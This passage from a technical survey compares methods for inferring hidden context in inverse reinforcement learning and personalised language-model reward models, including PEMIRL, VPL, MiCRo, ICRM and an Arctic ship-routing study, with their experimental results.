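4. Train the encoder to recover the codes from the resulting trajectories.
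5. Adjust the reward to make the codes easier to recover.
6. Adjust the reward to separate the other batch of demonstrations, with their own inferred codes, from the policy's trajectories.
7. Train the policy on the new reward.

Step 2 replaces the unknown distribution $p(m)$. Changing the reward changes which trajectories the policy should generate, so step 5 requires more than differentiating the encoder's output. The gradient in this step raises the reward of trajectories from which the encoder infers the code better than average and lowers the reward of the rest. Suppose the policy produces two equally likely trajectories for one code, and the encoder assigns that code probability 0.9 given the first trajectory and 0.5 given the second. The step then raises the reward of the first and lowers the reward of the second.

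The robot needs one demonstration to learn a new task. The encoder turns the demonstration into a code $\hat m$, which the robot can give to its existing policy and act on straight away. If the environment has changed since training, the robot can train a new policy on the reward $f_\theta(s,a,\hat m)$, but this takes a lot of practice. In a maze with a moved barrier, it took 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million when training on the true reward.

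### Imitating a new task

Yu and colleagues tested these two uses separately. To test imitation, they gave the methods one demonstration of each test task and left the dynamics unchanged. In the maze problem, a point has to travel round a barrier to a goal. In two other problems, one robot arm has to sweep an object to a target position, and another has to push a mug to a target position. Each of these three problems had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differed in the position of the goal. The Ant problem had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards.

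The baselines were ordinary adversarial IRL, which pools all the demonstrations, and two imitation methods with an encoder like PEMIRL's. Meta-IL trains its policy to copy the demonstrated actions, and Meta-InfoGAIL also trains it to fool a discriminator. The table gives the average true return, where higher is better.

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeping | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
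| Adversarial IRL, pooled | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |

The methods with an inferred code did much better than pooling on every problem except the Ant, where Meta-IL also did poorly. PEMIRL was clearly best at sweeping, but elsewhere it was about as good as the better imitation method. Learning a reward therefore brought little advantage when a copied policy still worked.

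### Reusing the reward after the environment changes

For the other test, Yu and colleagues showed the learner a demonstration in the original environment and then changed the dynamics. They moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, so the demonstrated route no longer led to the goal. They also disabled and shortened the Ant's front legs, so it had to walk differently.

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
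|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |
| Meta-IL policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL policy | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, pooled adversarial IRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator as reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |

The most informative comparison is between PEMIRL's policy and its reward, which both used the same inferred code. The policy still led the agent to the side of the maze where the gap used to be, while an agent trained on the reward found the new way round, because the reward had captured the goal and not just the route.

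The maze result is stronger because its goals did not appear in training. The Ant could walk in only two directions, so its test combined new dynamics with a known goal. The new policy there earned less than half of the expert's return.

The rewards used for comparison were also weak. One ignored the context, and the other came from a discriminator that becomes uninformative once the policy imitates well. Neither test includes a context-dependent reward learned from labelled tasks, so they do not show whether inferring the context works less well than knowing it.

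### Contexts that change within a task

PEMIRL keeps the same task code for the whole episode, but in a long task the robot's goal may change between stages. MH-AIRL, the hierarchical method of Chen and colleagues, therefore adds skill codes to the task code.

The task code comes from the same kind of mutual-information term as PEMIRL's. For the skills, Chen and colleagues use directed information, which only lets the learner infer the current skill from what has happened so far:

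$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\omega(Z_t \mid X_{0:t}, Z_{0:t-1}, C)\right] + H(Z_t \mid X_{0:t-1}, Z_{0:t-1}, C).$$

Here $C$ is the task code, $Z_t$ is the skill at step $t$, and $X_{0:t}$ is the states and actions up to that step. The first part rewards skills that are recognisable from behaviour. The entropy $H$ encourages the learner to use varied skills. Because the demonstrations contain no codes, training alternates between inferring the codes with the current networks and updating the networks.

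In one of the four tests, a simulated robot has to complete four kitchen jobs in a set order, such as moving the kettle and then opening a cabinet. The 24 sequences draw on seven jobs, and people provided the demonstrations. Across the four tests, MH-AIRL earned between 78% and 96% of the expert's return, compared with between 21% and 56% without the task code. It also did better than PEMIRL, which has no skill codes, and the margins were widest in the kitchen and in an Ant task with intermediate goals.

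These tests supplied the task variable directly, so they measure how well a robot performs a task once it has that variable. They provide little evidence about inferring the variable from a demonstration. In a further test, Chen and colleagues took skills learned in an open area and reused them in mazes. From demonstrations that moved only horizontally or vertically, MH-AIRL had learned four skills, one for each direction. Starting from these skills sped up learning in the mazes, but the researchers supplied a new reward for reaching the goal instead of using the inferred reward.

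Goals can also switch in the middle of an episode without forming a fixed sequence. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) estimates the current intention from the history using a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. The method predicted held-out behaviour better than competing methods in a gridworld, on recordings of mice in a labyrinth, and on a large set of robot-arm demonstrations. Accurate predictions of behaviour are weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are correct, and the mice's true rewards are unknown.

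### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

In all these methods, the learner groups trajectories by which reward would explain them, so a poor reward can spoil the grouping, and vice versa. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) separate grouping from reward learning with a three-stage method called CoMI-IRL.

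1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, compresses each trajectory into a code. Contrastive training passes every trajectory through the network twice with different random parts switched off. It pulls the two resulting codes together and pushes the codes of other trajectories away. It also pulls the codes of short segments towards that of the whole trajectory.
2. An algorithm links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, without being told how many there are.
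3. Ordinary adversarial IRL, or a similar imitation method, learns a separate reward for each group.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots with three or six kinds of behaviour each and 100 demonstrations of each kind. The main baseline, Ess-InfoGAIL, infers groups and rewards together. It must be given the number of groups in advance, and it also received labelled data equal to 1% of the amount of unlabelled data. The table scores how well each method's groups match the true ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

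| Robot | True number | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, true number | Ess-InfoGAIL, told 12 | K-means, true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Ess-InfoGAIL performed much worse with the wrong number of groups. K-means, a standard clustering method, matched CoMI-IRL on Pusher and Hopper when applied to the raw trajectories with the right number of groups. The behaviours were easy to tell apart on those two robots, so the contrastive codes mattered mainly for the other three.

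CoMI-IRL's rewards were also closer to the true ones on four robots. Mone and colleagues measured this with EPIC distance, which ignores differences in reward shaping and scale and is 0 for a perfect match. On HalfCheetah, for example, the distance was 0.37 for CoMI-IRL and 0.62 for the best version of Ess-InfoGAIL.

Reacher, a two-jointed arm, was the exception. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow up or down. Splitting six equal groups in half gives a score of 0.84, so CoMI-IRL's low score probably reflects the extra groups and not any mixing of targets. The true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target, but each of CoMI-IRL's rewards also favoured one elbow position. Their average distance from the true reward was 0.71, worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62. Taking the higher of the two elbow rewards for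 each target reduced CoMI-IRL's average to 0.54.

Whether the split is a mistake depends on the purpose, since a user may want to choose how the elbow bends. But different behaviour doesn't always mean a different reward, and a method that groups by behaviour alone can't distinguish a difference in preference from two equally good ways to do the same job. Each extra group also leaves less data for learning each reward, because the groups share nothing at that stage. When new kinds of behaviour appear, CoMI-IRL can keep its old rewards, but it has to fine-tune the encoder and learn another reward from the new group's demonstrations.

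### When the inferred context is wrong

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL without the mutual-information term. In the maze with the moved barrier, the reward it learned led to a return of −39.2, worse than both the full method (−14.1) and the policies that copied the old route. The full method scored −9.0 in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Changing the number of values in the code had a smaller effect. Codes of one, three and five numbers gave returns of −10.6, −14.1 and −15.4, although the task has three.

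The mutual-information term ensures that the code describes something about the trajectory, but not necessarily what the driver wants. Suppose some ambulance trips take place on wet roads, which the state already records, and the learner always practises on the same kind of road as in the demonstration. A code that means "wet" then fully satisfies the term, because the encoder can detect a wet road from any trajectory. The reward can ignore the code, and the urgency of the trip remains hidden. Drawing the road conditions afresh for each practice run removes this shortcut. PEMIRL's assumption that starting states don't depend on the context has the same effect, but real recordings may not satisfy it.

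A demonstration may not reveal its context, however good the encoder is. If a shortcut with one off-road stretch saves ten minutes, it scores 9 in an emergency and 5 on a routine transfer, so nearly every driver takes it on both kinds of trip. A learner that initially gave the two kinds of trip equal probability would still put the chance of an emergency at about 50% after seeing a driver take the shortcut. PEMIRL's encoder can represent this uncertainty, since it outputs a distribution. But the robot then draws one code from the distribution and trains on its reward as if the code were certain. A demonstration of a closer choice, such as the shortcut that saves three minutes, would reveal much more about the context.

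The most serious errors may come from contexts unlike any in training. Suppose an ambulance carries a patient with a spinal injury, and the weight on an off-road stretch is −20. The driver refuses a shortcut that would save fifteen minutes. The probability of refusing is about 1 in 22,000 under the routine reward and 1 in 1.2 million under the emergency reward. A learner that compares only these two rewards will be 98% sure that the trip is routine, although neither reward explains the refusal. It would then drive the injured patient over a shortcut to save six minutes.

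A method can avoid forcing an unusual trip into a known context if it can open a new cluster or check how improbable the demonstration is under every known reward. A shared prior would pull the estimate for such a trip towards the group mean. PEMIRL is not guaranteed to handle such a trip correctly, because its problem statement assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Its encoder returns a code for any trajectory, however unusual.

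### What a new context requires

PEMIRL needs a demonstration from each new context, while a mapping from labelled contexts needs only the label, such as an urgency of 0.5. To get a reward for a half-urgent trip from PEMIRL, someone must first make that trip, or a similar one, with the right priorities. If only the dynamics have changed, as in the maze, the demonstration can come from the old environment, but it must show the new goal.

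Supplying a code by hand would avoid the need for a demonstration, but someone would have to find the right code, as with MH-AIRL. The service could try different codes and look at the resulting behaviour, or it could run the encoder on a few trips of known urgency, although those trips would be labelled data.

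## Reward models for language models that read the context

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how vaccines work. Three plain sentences suit a ten-year-old, while a medical student needs an account of antigens and memory cells. A reward model usually receives only the prompt and an answer, and nothing in this prompt indicates who is asking. The better answer may also depend on the purpose (a school talk or an exam) and on the criterion (accuracy or brevity).

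People who compare answers have to guess the missing context too. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which two annotators agreed on the better answer only about 65% of the time. A standard reward model pools these judgements and ranks the answers by their Borda count, regardless of the context each annotator assumed.

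### Stating the context

Pitis and colleagues split the task in two: choose a context, then judge the answers given that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true advantage of one answer over another in the real context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate. If the model assumes the context $\hat c$, its error is at most

$$\left|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right| \;\le\; \underbrace{\left|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\right|}_{\text{judging}} + \underbrace{\left|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right|}_{\text{choosing the context}}.$$

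Suppose a medical student asks about vaccines, and the plain answer has a true advantage of −2. The model would estimate −1.5 for a medical student and +2 for a child. If it uses the child's context, its estimate is off by 4, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answer for a student and 3.5 from choosing the wrong context. When several contexts are possible, the first part becomes an average of the judging errors, weighted by each context's true probability, and the second part comes from errors in the probabilities the model assigns to the contexts.

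A more detailed context makes answers easier to judge, but the context is harder to choose. With no context, all the error comes from judging. When the context specifies the preferred answer, judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer.

To test judging alone, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. Some examples state a criterion, and others describe a scenario that implies it. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional facts and history, and the other calls for the effect on the food industry. Each of the two essays meets one criterion. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reward model on such data and tested it on new prompts.

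| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before fine-tuning | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| Reward model after fine-tuning | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |

Without the context, all three models perform at about chance. Their scores after fine-tuning are high partly because the same process generated the training and test examples and was designed to make the right answer clear. On another team's data, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.679 to 0.787, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.640.

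Models don't always adjust to a stated context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad answers higher, which should have reversed the models' preferences. On one data set, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters still chose the originally preferred answer 86.5% of the time. The fine-tuned model did so 29.3% of the time on that data set, but 51.8% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

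### Guessing the context from behaviour

Results on Chatbot Arena also show roughly how much accuracy depends on the choice of context. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 0.772 to 0.781 when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, but it rose to 0.909 when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had picked. The 0.909 figure overstates what a good guess could achieve, because a context written with knowledge of the person's choice can reveal that choice.

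A fairer test uses a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to reconstruct each profile from some of these choices, and the fine-tuned reward model used the reconstruction to predict the user's choices on new prompts. Average accuracy was 0.528 without a profile, 0.637 with a profile inferred from two choices, 0.762 with one inferred from 32 choices, and 0.803 with the true profile. Profiles inferred from 32 choices therefore gave 85% of the improvement that the true profiles gave. However, GPT-4 Turbo both simulated the users and inferred their profiles, and real people may be harder to describe.

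### A hidden variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents the user by a list of numbers, $z$, instead of a written profile. The method, VPL, resembles PEMIRL, but its encoder reads a user's comparisons instead of a demonstration. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but it doesn't need to describe that person.

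From a user's earlier comparisons $D_u$, the encoder produces a distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$. The reward model receives a draw from this distribution along with the prompt and answer. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(A \succ B \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where A is the answer the user preferred. The first term rewards codes that help predict the user's choices. The second keeps the codes close to a common prior $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help.

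Rewards learned this way can have very different scales for different users. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for one user and 0, 50 and 100 for another. Both users nearly always choose the higher-scoring answer, so their comparisons look almost the same, but the second user's rewards would dominate the training of a policy on both. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the answer beats the others. Both users' rewards then become roughly 0, 0.5 and 1. In simulated navigation, this worked better than the other rescaling methods they tried.

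The experiments on the language version used artificial users. In the Pets data, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the order of the middle two. In the other data, each user judges answers by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model.

| Data | One reward for everyone | VPL |
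|---|---|---|
| Pets, conflicting pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two criteria | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The encoder only has to identify which of two or four known types a user belongs to here, and four is already much harder than two. In the four-criterion data, a user's earlier choices can include questions on which several types agree, which reveal less about the user's type. VPL still did better than the baselines when a quarter of the user's earlier answers were reversed. With half reversed, the answers contain no information, and VPL did only as well as a single reward for all users.

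In simulated control tasks, VPL needed half as many answers from the user when it chose the questions expected to reveal the most about $z$. The language tests assumed that a new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey. Poddar and colleagues hope to replace this survey with preferences expressed in ordinary conversation.

### Reweighting several rewards

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) first learns several reward functions, called heads, that share one frozen language model. Training on ordinary comparisons lets each head specialise without labels for the criteria. In a later step, a small network called a router reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The predicted preference is the weighted average of the heads' predictions.

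The second stage adds a stated context to the prompt and retrains only the router, using a few comparisons made in known contexts. If head $k$ has weight $\omega_k$ and gives the person's actual choice a probability of $p_k$, its new weight is

$$f_k = \frac{\omega_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \omega_j\, p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls the size of the step. Suppose a user says "I'm new to this" and picks the plainer of two answers. Two heads start with weights of 0.5 each and give this choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With $\tau = 1$, the new weights are 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. With $\tau = 0.5$, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

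The router then learns to output these weights for that prompt and context. Suppose it also outputs weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for another beginner's question, and the two heads assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the plainer answer being preferred. The combined prediction is 0.7, up from 0.6 with equal weights. MiCRo therefore infers the reward functions but relies on a stated context to weight them.

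Shen and colleagues trained the router on 50 comparisons for each criterion. They grouped the preference-reversal data of Pitis and colleagues into nine criteria, such as clarity and humour. On this data, MiCRo reached an accuracy of 0.822, compared with 0.659 for a single reward and 0.784 for heads with fixed weights. Its lead over a single reward was smaller after training on other data. MiCRo scored 0.813 and the single reward 0.775 after training on HelpSteer2, which has five different criteria. After training on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons, they scored 0.811 and 0.800. Much of the 16-point lead in the first test is therefore probably due to a single reward learning badly from deliberately conflicting comparisons.

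### Putting examples in the input

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model to learn from comparisons in the same way. Its input includes a few example prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model scores new answers by the standard these examples imply.

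For each answer, their method, variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. Together, the outputs for answers A and B define a Beta distribution over the probability that A is better, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}, \qquad \kappa = \log(1+e^{s_A}) + \log(1+e^{s_B}) + 1.$$

The mean is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction, and a higher concentration means more certainty about it. Training raises the probability of the observed choice, but it also penalises distributions that are far from uniform. The penalty has weight $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so the model may be more confident when it has more of them. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest at

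$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues chose, the limit is 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for sixteen. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no such limit and keeps pushing the prediction towards 1.

On RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% with no examples. Examples are therefore an inefficient way to convey a general standard of quality that a fixed model can learn in advance.

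They are more useful when the standard changes. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in some of the examples and checked how often the model followed the reversed standard on moral dilemmas. Ideally, reversing 30% of the labels would reverse 30% of its choices. The average gap from this ideal was about 10 percentage points with eight examples and about 8 points with 64 examples. In a similar test on safety data with 32 examples, the gap was 10 points with the penalty and 25 points without it.

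The researchers also used ICRM to train a small language model on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 51.4% when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the reward and 50.4% when the reward came from checking the final answers. But with $\lambda = 0.5$, the model trained with ICRM solved 50.2%, so ICRM's advantage depends on the value of $\lambda$.

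### A bias that more examples don't remove

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, show that a simple transformer can misjudge a new person's preferences even with unlimited examples. They assume each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The transformer averages the feature differences in the examples, counting each as positive or negative according to the person's choice. It then estimates the person's weights by applying a fixed linear map learned in training.

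Choices don't vary linearly with weights. Suppose everyone in training gives accuracy and brevity each a weight of 1 or −1, and a new person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1. Each example compares two answers that differ by one unit on one of these features.

1. The person picks the more accurate answer 98.2% of the time and the briefer one 73.1% of the time.
2. Counting choices as +1 or −1, the averages are 0.964 and 0.462.
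3. The map learned in training multiplies these averages by 2.16, which is right for a weight of 1.
4. The estimated weights are therefore 2.09 and 1, instead of 4 and 1.

Suppose one answer is one unit better on accuracy and three units worse on brevity. The person prefers this answer because 4 − 3 is positive, but the transformer predicts the opposite because 2.09 − 3 is negative. More examples would not correct the prediction, because they only make the averages more precise, and the averages were already exact.

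Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only a transformer with a single layer of linear attention followed by a linear map, though they describe the result as a fundamental limit on what a transformer can learn from binary choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who picks the more accurate answer 98.2% of the time must have a weight of 4. The choices therefore contain the missing information, and a suitable nonlinear map would recover it.

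Response times offer another way to get the weights. Sun and colleagues assume that a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to faster choices. If $z$ is +1 or −1 for the choice and $t$ is the time taken, the difference in reward is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

In the example, the average times are 0.1205 for accuracy and 0.2311 for brevity, in the model's units. Dividing 0.964 and 0.462 by twice these times gives the correct weights, 4 and 1. Since the result of this division is linear in the weights, a linear map is now enough.

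The table shows how accurately the models predicted choices, for types of people seen in training and for new ones. The last two rows come from a real experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods.

| Test | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer, known types | 0.936 | 0.878 |
| Linear transformer, new types | 0.783 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2, known types | 0.925 | 0.905 |
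| GPT-2, new types | 0.694 | 0.875 |
| GPT-2, food choices, known types | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| GPT-2, food choices, new types | 0.631 | 0.705 |

Response times clearly help with new types, though they make results for known types somewhat worse in the simulations. GPT-2 also did much worse on new types without response times, although the theorem doesn't cover GPT-2. Applying the idea to chatbots would be difficult. The theory averages choices and times over several people with the same reward who answer the same questions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times are hard to collect reliably. The time someone takes to compare two long answers would also depend on how fast they read.

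### New prompts, new users and new criteria

A reward model can handle new prompts well and still fail with a new user or a new criterion. The experiments differ in which of these they tested.

| Method | Prompts | Users | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated context (Pitis and colleagues) | New | Five simulated profiles, not used in fine-tuning | Written for the new prompts by the same process |
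| VPL, language tests | Not tested separately | Simulated, same types as in training | Same as in training |
| MiCRo, same data set | New | Not tested | Same as in training |
| MiCRo, other training data | New | Not tested | New |
| ICRM | New | Not tested | New, including reversed standards |
| In-Context Reward Adaptation | No language prompts | New, simulated and real | New weights on known features |

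The evidence is therefore strongest for new prompts and weakest for real new users of a chatbot. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case with 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from a personalised question-answering data set. Each question comes with points that its user wanted covered. A language model wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them, and human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality.

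The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL, another personalised method, scored close to 50%. The main test leaves the user's history out of the input, so these scores mostly measure how well a model can guess personal wishes from the question alone and are weak evidence of how well it reads a user's context. Ma and colleagues left the history out because adding it in raw form made standard reward models less accurate. They also had to adapt the personalised methods, some of which expect several questions from each user. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

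Inferring a criterion from a few choices can also pick out the wrong one. *FleetPilot (2026)* warns that sparse comparisons leave a user's context-dependent preferences underdetermined and may lead a reward model to rely on spurious correlates. For instance, the preferred answers may all be both brief and accurate, just as keep-left and rain always occur together in the driving data. If the user can state the criterion, that would settle whether brevity or accuracy mattered. The calibrated features method took a similar shortcut by asking people about one feature at a time.

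Pitis and colleagues' reconstructed profiles combine the two approaches, because the model infers the context from choices but writes it in words. A user could read the profile and correct it, which they couldn't do with VPL's list of numbers, though the numbers may capture tastes that the user would struggle to describe.

### Following a harmful or mistaken context

A reward model that follows any context will also follow a bad one. Hong and colleagues found that ICRM followed reversed labels with up to 89% accuracy, even when the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest answers. They present this as evidence that the model adapts well, but it would be a serious weakness for a company that lets users supply the examples. ICRM's confidence penalty doesn't prevent this, because it limits the model's confidence but not which answers it can score higher.

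Shen and colleagues recognise that some of MiCRo's heads may learn harmful preferences. They suggest testing every head on safety data, switching off any that gives high scores to the rejected answers, and having people inspect the answers each head scores highest. This is practical for a fixed set of heads, but ICRM has no separate head to remove because the harmful standard comes from the examples.

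Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to answer when it remains uncertain about the user's preferences. That would help when the evidence about those preferences is contradictory, but not when the user clearly states a harmful aim or the model is confident in a wrong profile of the user.

A model that reads context better can even make a larger error when the context is mistaken. In the vaccine example, the model that wrongly assumed the question involved a child had an error of 4. A model that ignored the context and rated the two answers equally would have had an error of 2.

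A designer could keep part of the reward independent of the context, just as a yielding penalty can bypass the traffic rule in a hierarchy of modules. A penalty for dangerous instructions would then apply whatever the examples favoured. But someone would have to decide which standards should apply in every context. A doctor who asks about lethal drug doses may need a different answer from other users, and the reward model has only the stated context as evidence that the user is a doctor.

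## Comparing structured and latent-variable methods

Structured and latent-variable methods start from different information, so a structured method may perform better only because it has more. The table lists what each design needs and produces.

| Design | Training data | What the designer states | Needed in a new context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping from context to weights | Demonstrations, with the context as numbers | The form of the mapping, such as linear | The context's numbers | Reward weights for that context |
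| Hierarchy of modules (CHIRL) | Demonstrations, with a context label at every step | A graph of the context variables | Context labels | A reward composed from trained modules |
| Separate factors (ConTraIRL) | Expert states, with labels for dynamics, goal and stage | The two factors and the rules that define the stages | Labels and some expert states | A reward and a policy trained on it |
| Calibrated features | Answers about single features, then overall preferences | The list of features | A state that includes the context | Adjusted features and a person's weights |
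| Latent code (PEMIRL) | Unlabelled demonstrations | The length of the code | One demonstration | A code, plus a reward and a policy that take it as input |
| Language reward model that reads context | Comparisons with a written context, or grouped by user | Usually nothing about how contexts relate | A description, or a few of the user's choices | A score for each answer |

If CHIRL beat PEMIRL at the junction, the advantage might come from the graph or from the labels, which show CHIRL whether traffic keeps left. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a learner that gets the labels without the graph. If that learner did as well as CHIRL, the labels would be enough to explain the win.

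The data a method receives from the new context can matter more than how the method represents contexts. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL's return fell from 95% of the expert's to 4% when it had no states from the target context. None of the three methods compared with it exceeded 6% under that condition.

### A controlled test on Arctic ships

Latent-variable methods usually contain a neural network and are often compared with a simpler linear reward, so they can also perform better for a reason unrelated to context. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of context from that of the neural network. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, made between July and October of each year from 2016 to 2024.

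The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. The state has 20 features: five for wind, waves and sea ice, six for the ship's position and its relation to the destination, and nine fixed facts about the ship from a register. They compared three rewards:

- a linear reward shared by all ships, learned with maximum causal entropy IRL
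- a neural network shared by all ships, learned with adversarial IRL
- the same kind of network with a latent code for each ship, learned with PEMIRL.

The code is eight numbers that an encoder infers from three of the ship's other voyages. The two networks have the same architecture, optimiser and training budget, so the comparison tests only the effect of the code and its training objective. The table gives results for 41 ships that were absent from training, weighted equally. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the ships' actual moves.

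| Reward | Log-likelihood per move | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | −1.85 | 15.7% |
| Network, shared | −1.44 | 23.7% |
| Network with latent code | −1.62 | 19.8% |

Replacing the linear reward with a network raised the typical probability by 50.9%, and adding the latent code then reduced it by 16.5%. When every move counts equally, instead of every ship, the gain is 30.3% and the loss is about 12%. Comparing only PEMIRL with the linear reward would have shown a 26% improvement, which a researcher might have credited to the latent code.

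The shared network predicted better than the linear reward for 36 of the 41 ships. It helped most where the linear reward failed badly, raising the typical probability for the worst-predicted ship from 0.6% to 22%. The three rewards ranked in the same order on voyages from later months, and when the encoder used each ship's earliest voyages. In the Gulf of St Lawrence, the network again improved predictions (by 8.5%) and the code again worsened them (by 12.8%), although that test used a single training run and fewer features.

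### What the latent code had learned

Training can leave a latent code unused, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues examined what the code did. Changing the code alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action, so the reward depended on it. A linear probe, a simple model trained to predict known facts from the code, explained 63% of the variance in the nine facts about the ship. The code therefore largely repeated information that the reward already received as input.

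The preregistered feature-hiding test removed those nine facts from the state so that a code describing the ship could add new information. The shared network still did better, with a log-likelihood of −1.38 against −1.57 for the network with the code. The probe now explained only 14% of the variance in the hidden facts.

This test was less favourable to the latent code than it appears, because the shared network predicted slightly better without the nine facts than with them. Hiding them therefore left no loss of accuracy for the code to recover. Hiding a feature that improves the shared network's predictions would be a harder test of the claim that latent context is redundant.

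The linear reward did worse without the facts, scoring −2.08 instead of −1.85. Facts that stay constant during a voyage can still affect its choice of route, because routes differ in length. If a ship's size adds 1 to the reward at every step, a ten-step route gains 10 and a twelve-step route gains 12, which favours the longer route. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the facts cannot have affected the choice because a constant adds the same amount to every option, but this holds only when the routes have the same number of steps.

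Differences between ships did account for 33% of the variance in measures such as speed, turning and route straightness. However, only average speed varied more between ships than between voyages of the same ship, and the models predict only direction. The study could therefore miss a strong hidden preference, such as a captain's tendency to slow down in ice more than others do. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover speed control.

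They attribute most of the differences in speed to the routes. On routes with at least three voyages, the variance between ships was 3.66 times the variance within ships. After they subtracted each route's average speed, the ratio fell to 0.44. This is good evidence if several ships use each route. But if one ship makes all the voyages on a route, subtracting the route's average also removes any effect of the ship.

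The researchers also tested whether PEMIRL could find hidden preferences they had planted. They simulated ships that each had one of two styles, which favoured different compass directions. Knowing the true style would have raised the typical probability of the correct move by about 14% over a shared policy. Yet PEMIRL again predicted worse than the shared network (−1.60 against −1.48), and a probe could identify the style from PEMIRL's latent code no better than chance.

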